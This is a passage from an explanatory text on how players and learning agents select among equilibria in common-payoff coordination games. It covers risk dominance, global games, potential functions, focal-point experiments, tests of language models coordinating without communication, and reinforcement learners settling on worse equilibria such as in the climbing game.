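2. At both-B, it falls to d if the first player deviates and to c if the second does. The product is (b − d)(b − c).
3. Because a is larger than b, a − c is larger than b − c, and a − d is larger than b − d. All four differences are positive.
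4. So (a − c)(a − d) is larger than (b − c)(b − d), and both-A is risk-dominant as well.

The proof works because a deviation from either equilibrium leads to the same two mismatches. Players therefore lose more by deviating from the equilibrium that pays more. In Aumann's stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter gets 8 by deviating from both-Stag but 0 by deviating from both-Hare.

The earlier game in which both-A yields M, both-B yields 0 and a mismatch yields −1 fits this pattern. A is the better choice if the partner chooses A with probability greater than 1/(M + 2). This threshold is 1/3 when M is 1 and about one in a million when M is a million, and it is below 1/2 for every positive M.

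The proof limits the sum of the two players' minimum probabilities, but one of them can still be high. In Regan's variant of the button game, the value is 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, 5 if only Whiff pushes and 0 if only Poof does. The products are 50 for both pushing and 6 for neither pushing, so pushing together is risk-dominant. Whiff should push if Poof's probability of pushing is above 1/11, but Poof should push only if Whiff's is above 6/11. This is why Poof's best response to a coin-tossing partner was still not to push.

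With a third action, the guarantee weakens. Ui (1998), in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games*, gives this example, again with one shared payoff per cell:

| | Second player: a | Second player: b | Second player: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: a** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **First player: b** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **First player: c** | 2 | 0 | 3 |

All three matches are equilibria. The one in which both players choose a beats each of the others in a separate comparison, as the proof requires. But a first player who fears that the partner will choose c needs to be more than 3/5 sure that the partner will choose a before choosing it too, and so does a second player who fears b. The two thresholds add up to 6/5, which exceeds 1 because each player fears a different alternative.

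Adding a third action can also make the best equilibrium's action a poor choice against a random partner. Suppose Hi-Lo had an extra action, Wait, that gives both players −3 when paired with High and 0 otherwise. If the partner is equally likely to choose any of the three actions, High yields −1/3 on average and Low yields 1/3.

### What an agent believes about two partners

In the three-agent game, choosing A instead of B raises the team's payoff by 8 if both partners choose A. Otherwise, it lowers the payoff by 3, from 6 to 3 or from 3 to 0. So A is better for an agent exactly when the agent believes the probability that both partners will choose A is above 3/11, or about 0.27.

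If each partner tosses a fair coin, the probability that both choose A is only 1/4, which is why level-1 agents choose B. More generally, if each partner independently chooses A with probability p, both do so with probability p². A is then better only if p is above √(3/11), about 0.52, which is also the probability of choosing A in the randomised equilibrium.

Suppose instead that the agent thinks it equally likely that zero, one or two partners choose A. The probability that both choose A is then 1/3, which is above 3/11. A yields (3 + 0 + 8)/3 = 11/3 on average, and B yields (6 + 3 + 0)/3 = 3.

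There is a general reason why A wins under this belief. Write v(k) for the team's payoff when k agents choose A. If k partners choose A, an agent who switches from B to A changes the payoff by v(k + 1) − v(k). Adding up the three equally likely cases gives

[v(1) − v(0)] + [v(2) − v(1)] + [v(3) − v(2)] = v(3) − v(0) = 8 − 6 = 2.

The intermediate payoffs cancel, so it does not matter how far the team's payoff dips between all-B and all-A. They also cancel for any number of interchangeable agents with two actions.

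Under both beliefs, each partner is 50 per cent likely to choose A, but the beliefs differ in how the partners' choices are related. With coin tosses, learning that one partner chose A reveals nothing about the other. If all counts are equally likely, it raises the probability that the other partner chose A from 1/2 to 2/3. An agent would hold this second belief if it thought that both partners had the same unknown tendency to choose A and that every value of that tendency was equally likely. That seems reasonable for partners who learned from the same examples, and less so for partners who decide for unrelated reasons.

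The choice of belief matters more as the group grows. Van Damme and Carlsson compare several selection rules in stag hunts with many hunters, where hunting hare yields a fixed payoff whatever the others do. All the rules agree for two hunters. Suppose there are ten, a successful stag hunt is worth 1 to each, and it fails if anyone leaves. The rules then imply very different answers to how valuable a hare must be before everyone should choose it:

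| Selection rule | Hare is chosen if worth more than |
|---|---|
| Larger product of all the players' losses | 0.50 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance for many players | about 0.18 |
| Every number of stag hunters among the others equally likely | 0.10 |
| Each of the others tosses a fair coin | about 0.002 |

Harsanyi and Selten's rule for many players imagines an outside observer who assumes that each player expects the others either all to choose action A or all to choose action B. The observer treats every probability that a player might assign to the others choosing A as equally likely, and from this works out how likely each player is to choose each action. The players adopt these predictions as their starting beliefs, treat one another's choices as independent, and respond.

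In the three-agent game, an agent who expects the other two to choose the same action will choose A if the probability that they both choose A is above 3/11, so the observer predicts A with probability 8/11. If an agent's two partners each choose A independently with that probability, both choose A with probability 64/121, or about 0.53, and the agent's best response is A. All-B is therefore not risk-dominant in Harsanyi and Selten's sense, even though B is the better reply to partners who choose by tossing fair coins.

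With different payoffs, their rule does select the worse equilibrium. Suppose the team gets 6, 0, 7 or 8 when zero, one, two or three agents choose A. All-A and all-B are still the only equilibria without randomisation. An agent who deviates alone now lowers the payoff by only 1 from all-A, but by 6 from all-B. The observer predicts A with probability 1/7, and the rule selects all-B. Yet A is the better choice for an agent who expects the other two to toss coins, or who considers every number of A choices between them equally likely. Payoff and risk can therefore conflict again with three players, but which games show the conflict depends on how one extends risk dominance beyond two players.

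### Selection by slight uncertainty about payoffs

The belief that all counts are equally likely follows from a model of how players learn their payoffs. In a *global game*, chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error. In an example from Yildiz's *Global Games*, two partners get θ each if both invest. A partner who invests alone gets θ − 1, and one who doesn't invest gets 0. If both know θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, both investing and neither investing are equilibria.

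Suppose that each partner sees only a signal, equal to θ plus a small error, and that all values of θ over a wide range are equally likely beforehand. The signals then settle the matter:

1. A partner whose signal is above 1 invests whatever the other does, and one whose signal is below 0 never invests.
2. Suppose both partners have worked out that they will invest at any signal above some cutoff k. A partner whose signal is exactly k thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, so investing yields at least k − 1/2 on average.
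3. If k is above 1/2, that is positive. The partner should invest at k and at signals slightly below it, so the cutoff moves down. Repeating the step brings it down to 1/2.
4. The same reasoning from the other end rules out investing at any signal below 1/2.

The partners therefore invest if their signals are above 1/2 and don't if they are below. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare connect this result to risk dominance. A partner loses θ by deviating alone when both invest and 1 − θ by deviating alone when neither does, so investing becomes risk-dominant when θ passes 1/2. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved more generally that, in games with two players and two actions, eliminating dominated strategies step by step leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero. When θ is 0.4, neither partner invests, although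 both would gain if they both did.

With more players, someone at the cutoff has to estimate how many of the others saw a higher signal. If everyone's errors come from the same distribution, this player's error is equally likely to have any rank among them, so every number of others above the cutoff is equally likely, however small the errors are. In the ten-hunter example this gives the threshold of 0.10, so a hare worth a fifth of a share of the stag is enough to end the hunt. For interchangeable agents with two actions and one common payoff, the better action under the same belief is the one that pays more when everyone chooses it, because the payoffs from split choices cancel.

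Whether the stag hunt survives also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance ε of coming across an unusually tempting hare. If n hunters are needed, the stag hunt can survive as long as (1 − ε)^(n − 1) is at least the ordinary payoff from staying out. With ten hunters and a 1 per cent chance of temptation, that payoff can be as high as 0.91. A shared but blurred signal makes each hunter worry about what the others think the others saw, whereas independent temptations don't. Van Damme and Carlsson argue that the choice of model has to depend on the situation.

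### The common payoff as a potential function

Kajii and Morris (1997) instead start with an equilibrium of a game whose payoffs everyone knows and ask how well it holds up when players are no longer certain of them. An equilibrium is *robust* if every slightly disturbed version of the game has an equilibrium in which the players almost always behave as they do in the original equilibrium. In such a version, all players very likely have the original payoffs and know their own, but they may be unsure what the others know.

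One test for robustness uses *p-dominance*, which *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) introduced for games with many actions. Each player has a lowest probability p such that playing their part of the equilibrium is a best response whenever they are at least that sure that all the others will play theirs. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the equilibrium is robust. With two players and two actions, this is the condition for risk dominance. In the three-agent game, each agent's probability for all-A is 3/11, and the total of 9/11 is less than 1, so all-A is robust.

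Ui's game with actions a, b and c fails the test, since its best equilibrium needs a total of 6/5. But Ui used a *potential function* to prove that this equilibrium is robust anyway. Such a function assigns a number to every joint choice so that, whenever one player switches alone, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as the number. Not every game has a potential function, but every identical-interest game does, because the common payoff is one.

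Aumann's stag hunt also has a potential function, which is 1 at both-Stag, 7 at both-Hare and 0 at the two mismatches. A hunter who leaves both-Stag loses 1, and one who leaves both-Hare loses 7, just as in the original table. In terms of individual incentives, the stag hunt is therefore a Hi-Lo game with Hare as High. The hunters' actual payoffs rank the two equilibria the other way round, which cannot happen in a team, where the shared payoff is itself the potential.

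Ui proved that a joint choice with higher potential than every other is robust to disturbances in which any player with unusual payoffs has one action that is best whatever the others do. In an identical-interest game, that joint choice is the best equilibrium, if no other ties with it. The proof is short, and the three-agent game shows how it works.

1. Suppose that all three agents are normal with probability 1 − ε, and that otherwise at least one of them is committed to a fixed action.
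2. Among all the rules that the normal agents could follow, take the combination with the highest expected payoff according to the original table. No normal agent can gain by changing its rule alone, since any gain would raise that maximum. The combination is therefore an equilibrium.
3. If every normal agent simply chose A, the expected payoff would be at least 8(1− ε), because the table contains nothing below 0.
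4. Let q be the probability that the best combination leads to all-A. Every other outcome pays at most 6, so its expected payoff is at most 8q + 6(1 − q).
5. This must be at least 8(1 − ε), so q is at least 1 − 4ε.

If the chance of a committed agent is 1 per cent, all-A therefore occurs at least 96 per cent of the time in this equilibrium. The guarantee depends on how much better the best outcome is. If the payoff from all-A were 6.1 instead of 8, the guarantee would fall to 39 per cent.

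Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023), in *Strict robustness to incomplete information*, extended the result to players who may be slightly wrong about their own payoffs. Their version requires the game to be *supermodular*, which for two actions means that switching to A never becomes less attractive as more of the others choose A. The three-agent game is supermodular, since the gain from switching is −3, −3 and 8 when zero, one and two others choose A, and all-A is its only equilibrium that is robust in this stricter sense. The variant with payoffs 6, 0, 7 and 8 is not supermodular, because the gain rises from −6 to 7 and then falls to 1. Ui's original theorem still applies to it, even though Harsanyi and Selten's rule selects all-B. Morris and colleagues left open whether the stricter result needs supermodularity.

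Robustness guarantees that if agents have small doubts about payoffs, the game still has an equilibrium close to the best one, but the agents may play a different one. All-B remains an equilibrium of the undisturbed game. Step 2 of the proof finds the good equilibrium by maximising the team's payoff over everyone's rules at once, which an agent choosing separately cannot do.

Models of adjustment over time give the potential function a more direct role. Hofbauer and Sorger studied symmetric two-player games in which far-sighted players revise their choices to maximise discounted future payoffs. When the players are patient enough, the state with the highest potential is the only one that play can reach from any starting point and does not then leave. In *Log-linear dynamics and local potential*, Okada and Tercieux (2012) obtained a similar selection result for players who make repeated mistakes,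 provided supermodularity holds.

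## Focal points: coordinating on what stands out

Payoff dominance and risk dominance both compare payoffs, so neither helps players choose between equilibria with the same payoffs. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if they could not talk first. Any place and time would do as long as both chose it, yet the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*, an option that players expect each other to choose because it stands out.

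Suppose two players each choose one of ten identical boxes and win a prize if they choose the same one. If both choose at random, they match with probability 1/10. Now suppose one box is painted red, which changes no payoffs. If each player chooses the red box with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, they match with probability 0.7² + 9 × (0.3/9)² = 0.5, so a match is five times as likely as before.

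Schelling asked 42 people to name heads or tails in the hope of matching a partner, and 36 said heads. Two of them drawn at random would match about three times in four, while two people tossing coins would match half the time. Schelling concluded that a theory of rational play should not ignore the labels on choices if ordinary people do better by using them.

### Whether salience is a reason to choose

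The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on these games, as Sugden discusses in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*. For Lewis, precedent is one source of salience. An option can stand out because it worked last time, and each further success makes people more confident that others will choose it again. The result is a convention that nobody has to agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a response to W. V. Quine's question about how language could rest on convention when its first speakers had no way to convene.

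Precedent needs interpretation, though. Suppose Ann and Ben are on the phone when the line goes dead, and they want exactly one of them to call back. Last time, Ann had made the original call, and she called back. This time, Ben made the original call. Doing the same as last time could mean that Ann calls back or that the original caller, now Ben, does. Sugden therefore argues in *Salience, inductive reasoning and the emergence of conventions* that conventions can emerge spontaneously only among people who share conceptions of salience.

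The philosopher Margaret Gilbert raised a more basic objection. Suppose both players know that the red box stands out, know that the other knows it, and so on. As in the Hi-Lo regress, this gives neither a reason to expect the other to choose red. People may well tend to choose whatever stands out, but then they coordinate because of that tendency, not because they are rational.

Gilbert is right about what follows from rationality alone, but in a pure matching game, even a very weak belief about the partner can give a player a reason to choose one option over the others. If a player thinks the partner is 11 per cent likely to choose red and 9.9 per cent likely to choose each of the other nine boxes, red is the best response. In limited-depth theories, this belief can come from a few level-0 players who like red.

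*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) distinguishes three kinds of salience. An option has *primary* salience for a person if it comes to mind when they simply pick something, and *secondary* salience if they expect it to have primary salience for others. It has *Schelling* salience if it is selected by a rule that would work well if everyone followed it. Team reasoners look for such a rule, which may select an option that hardly anyone would pick for its own sake.

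### What players notice

Bacharach added that players can choose an option for its distinguishing feature only if they notice it. In his *variable frame* theory, a player's frame is the set of features that occur to them, and partners may have different frames.

Suppose two players each choose one of ten balls and win if they choose the same one. Two balls are yellow and eight are blue, and one of the blue balls has a faint scratch. Both players see the colours, but each notices the scratch only with probability v, independently of the other. Each sees the balls in a different random arrangement, so they can't use position to coordinate.

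1. If both players choose a yellow ball at random, they match half the time.
2. Suppose instead that a player who notices the scratch chooses the scratched ball, and one who doesn't chooses a yellow ball. They match if both notice, or if neither does and they happen on the same yellow ball. The probability is v² + (1 − v)²/2.
3. If v is 0.8, this comes to 0.66, so using the scratch helps.
4. If v is 0.4, it comes to only 0.34, and they would do better to ignore the scratch.

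But they may be unable to ignore it. When v is 0.4, a player who notices the scratch and expects the other to choose that ball if they notice it too has a 0.4 chance of matching by choosing it, but only a 0.3 chance with any particular yellow ball. Neither player gains by changing alone, so they are in a Pareto-dominated equilibrium, which arises because players sometimes notice an extra detail.

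Sugden's 1995 theory concerns how labels reach the players. Each player sees the options under labels produced by a partly random process, and can only follow a rule stated in terms of those labels. A good rule leads both players to the same option. Suppose two people choose from the same ten towns, but each has the list in a different random order. "Choose the first on the list" leads them to the same town one time in ten, while "choose the first alphabetically" always does. If their lists have the same order, both rules always work, and the players need a way to choose between the rules.

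### Picking, guessing and coordinating

Mehta and colleagues tested whether people who are trying to coordinate do more than name their favourites. They asked 88 people to answer a series of questions however they liked, and another 90 to try to match the answers of an unknown partner. Asked to name a day of the year, the first group gave 75 different dates. The most popular was 25 December, chosen by about 6 per cent of that group, compared with 44 per cent of the second. The most popular colour was blue in the first group, with 39 per cent, and red in the second, with 59 per cent.

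These results rule out the idea that people merely pick what they like and match by luck, but they don't show whether the second group predicted what others would pick or looked for a good rule. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tried to separate the two explanations with experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants picked an option, some guessed what a partner had picked, and some tried to coordinate. Guessers and coordinators should give similar answers if coordination depends on predicting other people's picks. If it depends on finding a good rule, coordinators may converge on an odd one out that guessers ignore.

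The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham experiment supported limited-depth reasoning. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two randomly drawn participants in each experiment chose the same option, as a multiple of the rate from random choice. In Amsterdam, this was 1.12 for picking, 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating, so coordinators did something that guessers didn't. In Nottingham, the figures were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18, so guessing accounted for most of the gain over picking.

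One Nottingham question gave people a choice of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Ontario is the only one outside the United States, so people looking for the odd one out would choose it. Most people chose Florida instead, both when guessing and when coordinating. The two experiments differed in their participants and questions, and it isn't clear which difference mattered. People can apparently coordinate in either way.

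### Labels against payoffs

Labels work less well once the payoffs differ between players. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked pairs of people to choose X or Y and paid them only if they matched. When a match on either letter paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, which gives randomly paired players a 64 per cent chance of matching. In another version, a match paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, and the letter determined who got more. The matching rate fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected if players chose by tossing coins.

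Most players chose the letter that favoured their partner, so greed doesn't explain this. But when the difference was $1 or $5, most chose the letter that favoured themselves, and they matched 46 or 47 per cent of the time. Crawford and colleagues suggest that some mixture of limited-depth and team reasoning explains this pattern. The problem remained when they used more recognisable labels, asking participants to imagine choosing between two Chicago skyscrapers, the Sears Tower and the less famous AT&T Building.

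Schelling's informal results were more encouraging. He posed a hypothetical game in which matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reversed the amounts. Of the 22 players who would get more from heads, 16 chose it, as did 15 of the 22 who would get less. If each player were paired at random with one from the other group, they would match 58 per cent of the time. Players may have found it easier to give up a dollar because the money was hypothetical.

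In an identical-interest game, a label cannot favour one player over another, but it can still draw attention to an option that is worse for everyone. In the usual Hi-Lo game, a player should follow a prominent label on Low if they are more than 2/3 sure that their partner will follow it. If High pays only 1.1, being 53 per cent sure is enough. Each player then has good reason to choose Low, the partner's choice confirms their expectation, and the precedent makes Low even more prominent the next time.

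Larger groups can get stuck in the worse equilibrium more easily. In the three-agent game, B is the better reply even when each partner is equally likely to choose either action. So if B is the default, agents will all choose it even if they expect each partner to do so only half the time, and the team will get 6 instead of 8.

Sometimes choosing the worse equilibrium is sensible, however. Suppose there are three options, where matching pays 10, 10 and 9, and failing to match pays 0. If nothing distinguishes the two options that pay 10, players who aim for them match half the time and get 5 on average. Only one option pays 9, so both players can single it out and get 9. Matching on it is a Pareto-dominated equilibrium, but the players have no reliable way to reach a better one.

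This kind of game also separates team reasoning from a simpler account in which players respond to a partner who chooses at random. Bardsley and Ule (2017) compare the two accounts in *Focal points revisited*. Against a random partner, an option that pays 10 yields 10/3 on average, and the one that pays 9 yields 3. The simpler account therefore predicts that players will choose a 10, while team reasoning predicts that they will choose the 9.

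### Language models choosing without communication

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. They asked each question 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. In the guessing and coordinating versions, they told the model that its partner was another language model. Their main analysis covered seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss families. The table compares people with pooled answers from three large Llama models and two large Qwen models. Each figure is the observed matching rate divided by the rate expected from random choice.

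| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, picking** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinating** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, picking** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, coordinating** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models match about as often as people or more often, but they do so even when they have no reason to. People match far more often when they are trying to coordinate than when they are just picking, while the models improve only slightly. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from similar training, and little from thinking about the partner. The models' advantage also shrinks when they are less alike. With all seven models pooled, people clearly did better at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham.

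One Nottingham question offered money, chocolate, champagne, a trophy or nothing as the prize, but these were only labels and every option scored the same. Two people trying to coordinate matched 87 per cent of the time, mostly on money. The models matched 54 per cent of the time when the task was to coordinate and 56 per cent when it was just to pick.

When nothing else distinguished the options, the models also often chose the first on the list, which people rarely do. Some explained that another language model would probably do the same. In Sugden's terms, this rule works only if both partners see the same order. It also inflates the scores somewhat. A model that always chose the first of five options, with a different option first in each of the three orders, would match itself about a third of the time. That is 1.6 times the rate from random choice, well above the score for people who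 were just picking.

Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B and found that more reasoning did not reliably improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. After longer deliberation, the model often still chose the first option. Models also relied on distinctions that few partners would think of. Offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, whereas people mostly chose 2000 when they were guessing. As with Bacharach's scratched ball, an unusual feature is useful only if the partner is likely to notice it.

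Telling the models which features to use was more effective. Aharon and colleagues told them that they and a human partner were both from Nottingham and should choose with that in mind. On a question about times of the week, the models then chose Saturday night almost every time and matched about 95 per cent of the time. The same instruction didn't help with the question about American states and Ontario. Telling the models to choose the most distinctive option raised their matching rate on that question to about 57 per cent when coordinating, nearly the same as for people. But the models matched on Ontario and people matched on Florida, so a model and a person would usually have failed to match.

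Without special instructions, adding gpt-oss-120B's answers to those of people lowered the human coordination score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The instruction about a shared home city reduced these losses to 0.09 and 0.49. High agreement among copies of a model is therefore a poor guide to how well it will coordinate with people.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning about the partner more directly in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. They told each of 13 models that its counterpart was the same model, showed it a payoff table with two to ten actions, and had the two copies choose once without communicating. They also rotated the action labels to control for a preference for the first option. A score of 1 means the best joint outcome, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 the worst outcome in the table. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds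 of game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. Scores varied widely among the 11 open-weight models, which were all fairly small.

A positive score doesn't mean the copies found the best equilibrium. In Hi-Lo, if the randomised equilibrium counts as 0, two copies that always choose Low score 0.25. The payoffs also generally differed between outcomes, so copies could often match by looking for the largest payoff, without using a label.

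Games that reward the two players for choosing different actions are more informative, because similarity is a handicap there. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in these games, close to the worst possible result. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this to identical copies reasoning their way to the same action. The two larger commercial models did much better, which similar habits alone can't explain. These models may have reasoned about the two players' separate roles, but Sinishaw and colleagues could not distinguish the models' abilities from differences in how the companies run them.

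The open-weight models did worse in games between two teams of two or three agents. In the team game that rewarded both teams for choosing similar mixtures of actions, the best score was 0.13 with two actions, and every model scored below 0 with three. Sinishaw and colleagues left the commercial models out of the team games because of cost.

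## How learning agents settle on a worse equilibrium, and training methods that counter it

Theories of payoff dominance, risk dominance and focal points mostly concern players who choose once. Software agents in training play the same game thousands of times and adjust as they go. They can still miss the best joint choice, even though they all try to raise the same payoff. Each agent controls only its own part of the joint choice, and a rule that improves one part at a time can stop at any equilibrium, including a bad one.

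### Best responses, fictitious play and gradients

The simplest such rule is *alternating best responses*. One player at a time looks at what the others are doing and switches if that would raise the payoff. In an identical-interest game, every switch raises the team's payoff, so the players never return to a joint choice they have left. Since there are finitely many joint choices, the process must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium.

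Suppose the agents in the three-agent game start at random and a randomly chosen agent moves at each step. If at most one agent starts on A, they end at all-B. If two start on A, the team reaches all-A if the agent on B moves first, but if either of the others does, it switches to B and the remaining agent on A follows. The team reaches all-A a quarter of the time and all-B the rest.

The players must take turns here, because if two Hi-Lo players start on different actions and both respond at the same time, they swap actions forever and never match.

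In *fictitious play*, each player counts how often the others have chosen each action, treats these frequencies as probabilities, and chooses a best response to them. Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved that the frequencies approach the set of equilibria in every identical-interest game. Their result also covers games whose payoffs differ between players but whose best responses match those of an identical-interest game.

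The theorem does not specify which equilibrium the players approach. Suppose both Hi-Lo players begin as if they had already seen the other choose Low three times and High once. Each estimates the chance of High at 1/4, below the 1/3 needed to justify choosing it, so both choose Low. Their estimates then fall to 1/5, then 1/6, and they choose Low forever. The same would happen if High paid 2.9, since the threshold would still be above 1/4.

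The frequencies of players' actions can even approach an equilibrium while the players never coordinate, a problem that *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* credits to Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps. Suppose two players get 1 if they match on Left or Right and 0 otherwise. The first starts with half a count on Right and the second with half a count on Left, so in round one the first plays Right and the second plays Left. Each player's counts then favour the other action, so both switch and miss each other again. This repeats in every round. Both frequencies approach 1/2, which is the randomised equilibrium, but the players always get 0.

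Fictitious play can also be very slow. *Monte Carlo Fictitious Play for Finding Pure Nash Equilibria* describes the computation it needs as exponential and offers a sampling version that is guaranteed to find a pure equilibrium in finite time, though that equilibrium may still be a bad one.

The third rule, *gradient ascent*, is closest to how neural networks learn. Each player repeatedly makes small changes to its action probabilities in the direction that raises the expected payoff. In an identical-interest game, all players are increasing the same quantity, the team's expected payoff, and they stop at a local maximum. In the three-agent game, A is the better choice only if each partner's probability p of choosing it is above about 0.52, so agents that start at p = 1/2 all move towards B. As p falls, the loss from choosing A grows, which strengthens the pull towards B.

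### The climbing game

In *reinforcement learning*, agents don't know the payoff table and have to estimate it from the rewards they receive. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, designed a small game that shows how this can go wrong. Both players receive the payoff in the cell:

| | Column player: 1 | Column player: 2 | Column player: 3 |
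|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row player: 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row player: 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Early in training, both players choose almost at random to find out what their actions yield. Against a random partner, the row player's three actions average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, and the column player's average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Learning then follows a predictable path:

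1. Both players come to prefer action 3, which pays 5.
2. With the column player now mostly on 3, the row player finds that 2 pays 6 and switches to it.
3. With the row player on 2, the column player finds that 2 pays 7 and switches too.
4. Both are now on 2. Switching alone to 1 would yield −30, and switching alone to 3 would yield 0 for the row player and 6 for the column player. They stay at 7 and never reach 11.

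Claus and Boutilier's agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q for each action and, after a reward r, moves it part of the way towards r, to Q + λ(r − Q), where the learning rate λ is between 0 and 1. *Independent learners* do this for their own actions only and treat the other agent as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is exact only while the other agents' behaviour stays the same, which it doesn't if they are learning too. *Joint action learners* see what the other agent did, so they can estimate every cell of the payoff table and track how often the other agent chooses each action.

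The second kind of learner, the joint action learner, coordinated only slightly faster in a simple matching game and followed the same path in the climbing game. Even when it has learned that the top left cell has a payoff of 11, it still values each of its actions by averaging over its predictions of what its partner will do. It therefore has the same difficulty as a Hi-Lo player who knows the whole payoff table.

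Claus and Boutilier give conditions under which both kinds of learner almost certainly reach an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. The learning rate must fall at a suitable speed, agents must keep trying every action, and exploration must gradually fall to zero. The last condition also slows the climb from 5 to 6 to 7, because each step requires some exploration, which becomes rarer over time. A long memory slows a joint action learner further, because it needs many observations to detect that its partner has changed strategy.

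### Relative overgeneralisation

This effect is generally called *relative overgeneralisation*. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, say it occurs when agents prefer a worse equilibrium because each agent's action in it does better than its action in the better equilibrium when the others act arbitrarily. They credit the term to R. Paul Wiegand's 2004 work on cooperative evolutionary algorithms, which found that the effect can pull agents into a worse equilibrium even when they explore a great deal.

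It does not require heavy penalties. Wei and Luke give a game in which the worst payoff is 0:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Against a random partner, action a averages 3.3, b averages 3.7 and c averages 4.3. Agents that compare these averages tend to settle on both playing c, for a payoff of 7. Action c does well because it earns nearly as much when the partner plays b, whereas a earns a payoff only when the partner also plays a.

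Wei and Luke say that the effect needs at least three actions per player. This is right for two players. If each has only two actions, the best equilibrium is also risk-dominant, so against a random partner at least one player does better by playing their part of it than by playing the other action. With a third player, two actions are enough, as in the three-agent game, where B does better than A against random partners.

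Penalties make the effect stronger. In Claus and Boutilier's *penalty game*, matching on action 1 or action 3 gives 10, matching on action 2 gives 2, pairing 1 with 3 gives a penalty k, and every other pair gives 0. Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, actions 1 and 3 average (10 + k)/3 and action 2 averages 2/3, so action 2 looks better once k is below −8. In their simulations, larger penalties made agents less likely to reach a payoff of 10, and k = −100 made convergence to action 2 virtually certain.

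### Worst-case and average losses

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning rule leads to it. In Hi-Lo under gradient ascent, if the players start with probabilities x and y of choosing High, the first gains 3y − 1 by choosing High instead of Low, and the second gains 3x − 1. The sum x + y therefore rises when it is above 2/3 and falls when it is below. The basin of both-Low is the triangle where x + y is below 2/3, which has an area of 2/9. If every starting point is equally likely, the players reach both-Low two times in nine, and their average final payoff is 16/9, or about 1.78, compared with 1 at the worst equilibrium without randomisation.

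If the payoff for High is w instead of 2, the basin of both-Low has area 2/(w + 1)². When w is 100, the best equilibrium has 100 times the payoff of the worse one, but players reach the worse one in only about one of every 5,100 starts.

Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024) generalize this contrast in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*. The usual worst-case measure divides the best outcome's payoff by the worst equilibrium's, while theirs weights each equilibrium by the size of its basin. They study symmetric two-player, two-action games in which the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant, rescaled so that the smallest payoffs have a standard form. The worst-case ratio has no upper limit in these games, but the average ratio for gradient learning is at most 2. When the players' payoffs are identical, the two kinds of dominance always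 agree, and the formula above gives a smaller maximum of about 1.13, with the payoff for a mismatch set to 0.

They also ran simulations of games with up to 20 actions in which players are rewarded only for choosing the same action, using 100 random games of each size and 1,000 starting points per game. With 20 actions, the average ratio was 1.11 for gradient learning and 1.21 for replicator dynamics, in which an action gains probability in proportion to how common it already is and how well it does.

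These figures probably make learning look safer than it is. In the simulated games every mismatch gives a payoff of 0, so the action with the best match also does best on average against a random partner, and relative overgeneralisation can't occur. The simulations also draw starting points evenly, whereas learning systems usually start close to random choice. If the three agents in the running example all start with the same probability of choosing A, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, they reach all-A about 48 per cent of the time. If they always start very near 1/2, they never reach it, because the starting probability has to be above 0.52.

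### Judging actions by their better results

The most direct way to counter relative overgeneralisation is to discount the bad results that come from a partner's exploration. *Distributed Q-learning*, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller introduced in 2000, ignores them entirely. An agent raises its estimate of an action's value only when a reward exceeds it, so the estimate is the best reward the action has produced. In the climbing game, the row player's estimates become 11, 7 and 5, and the column player's become 11, 7 and 6, so both choose action 1.

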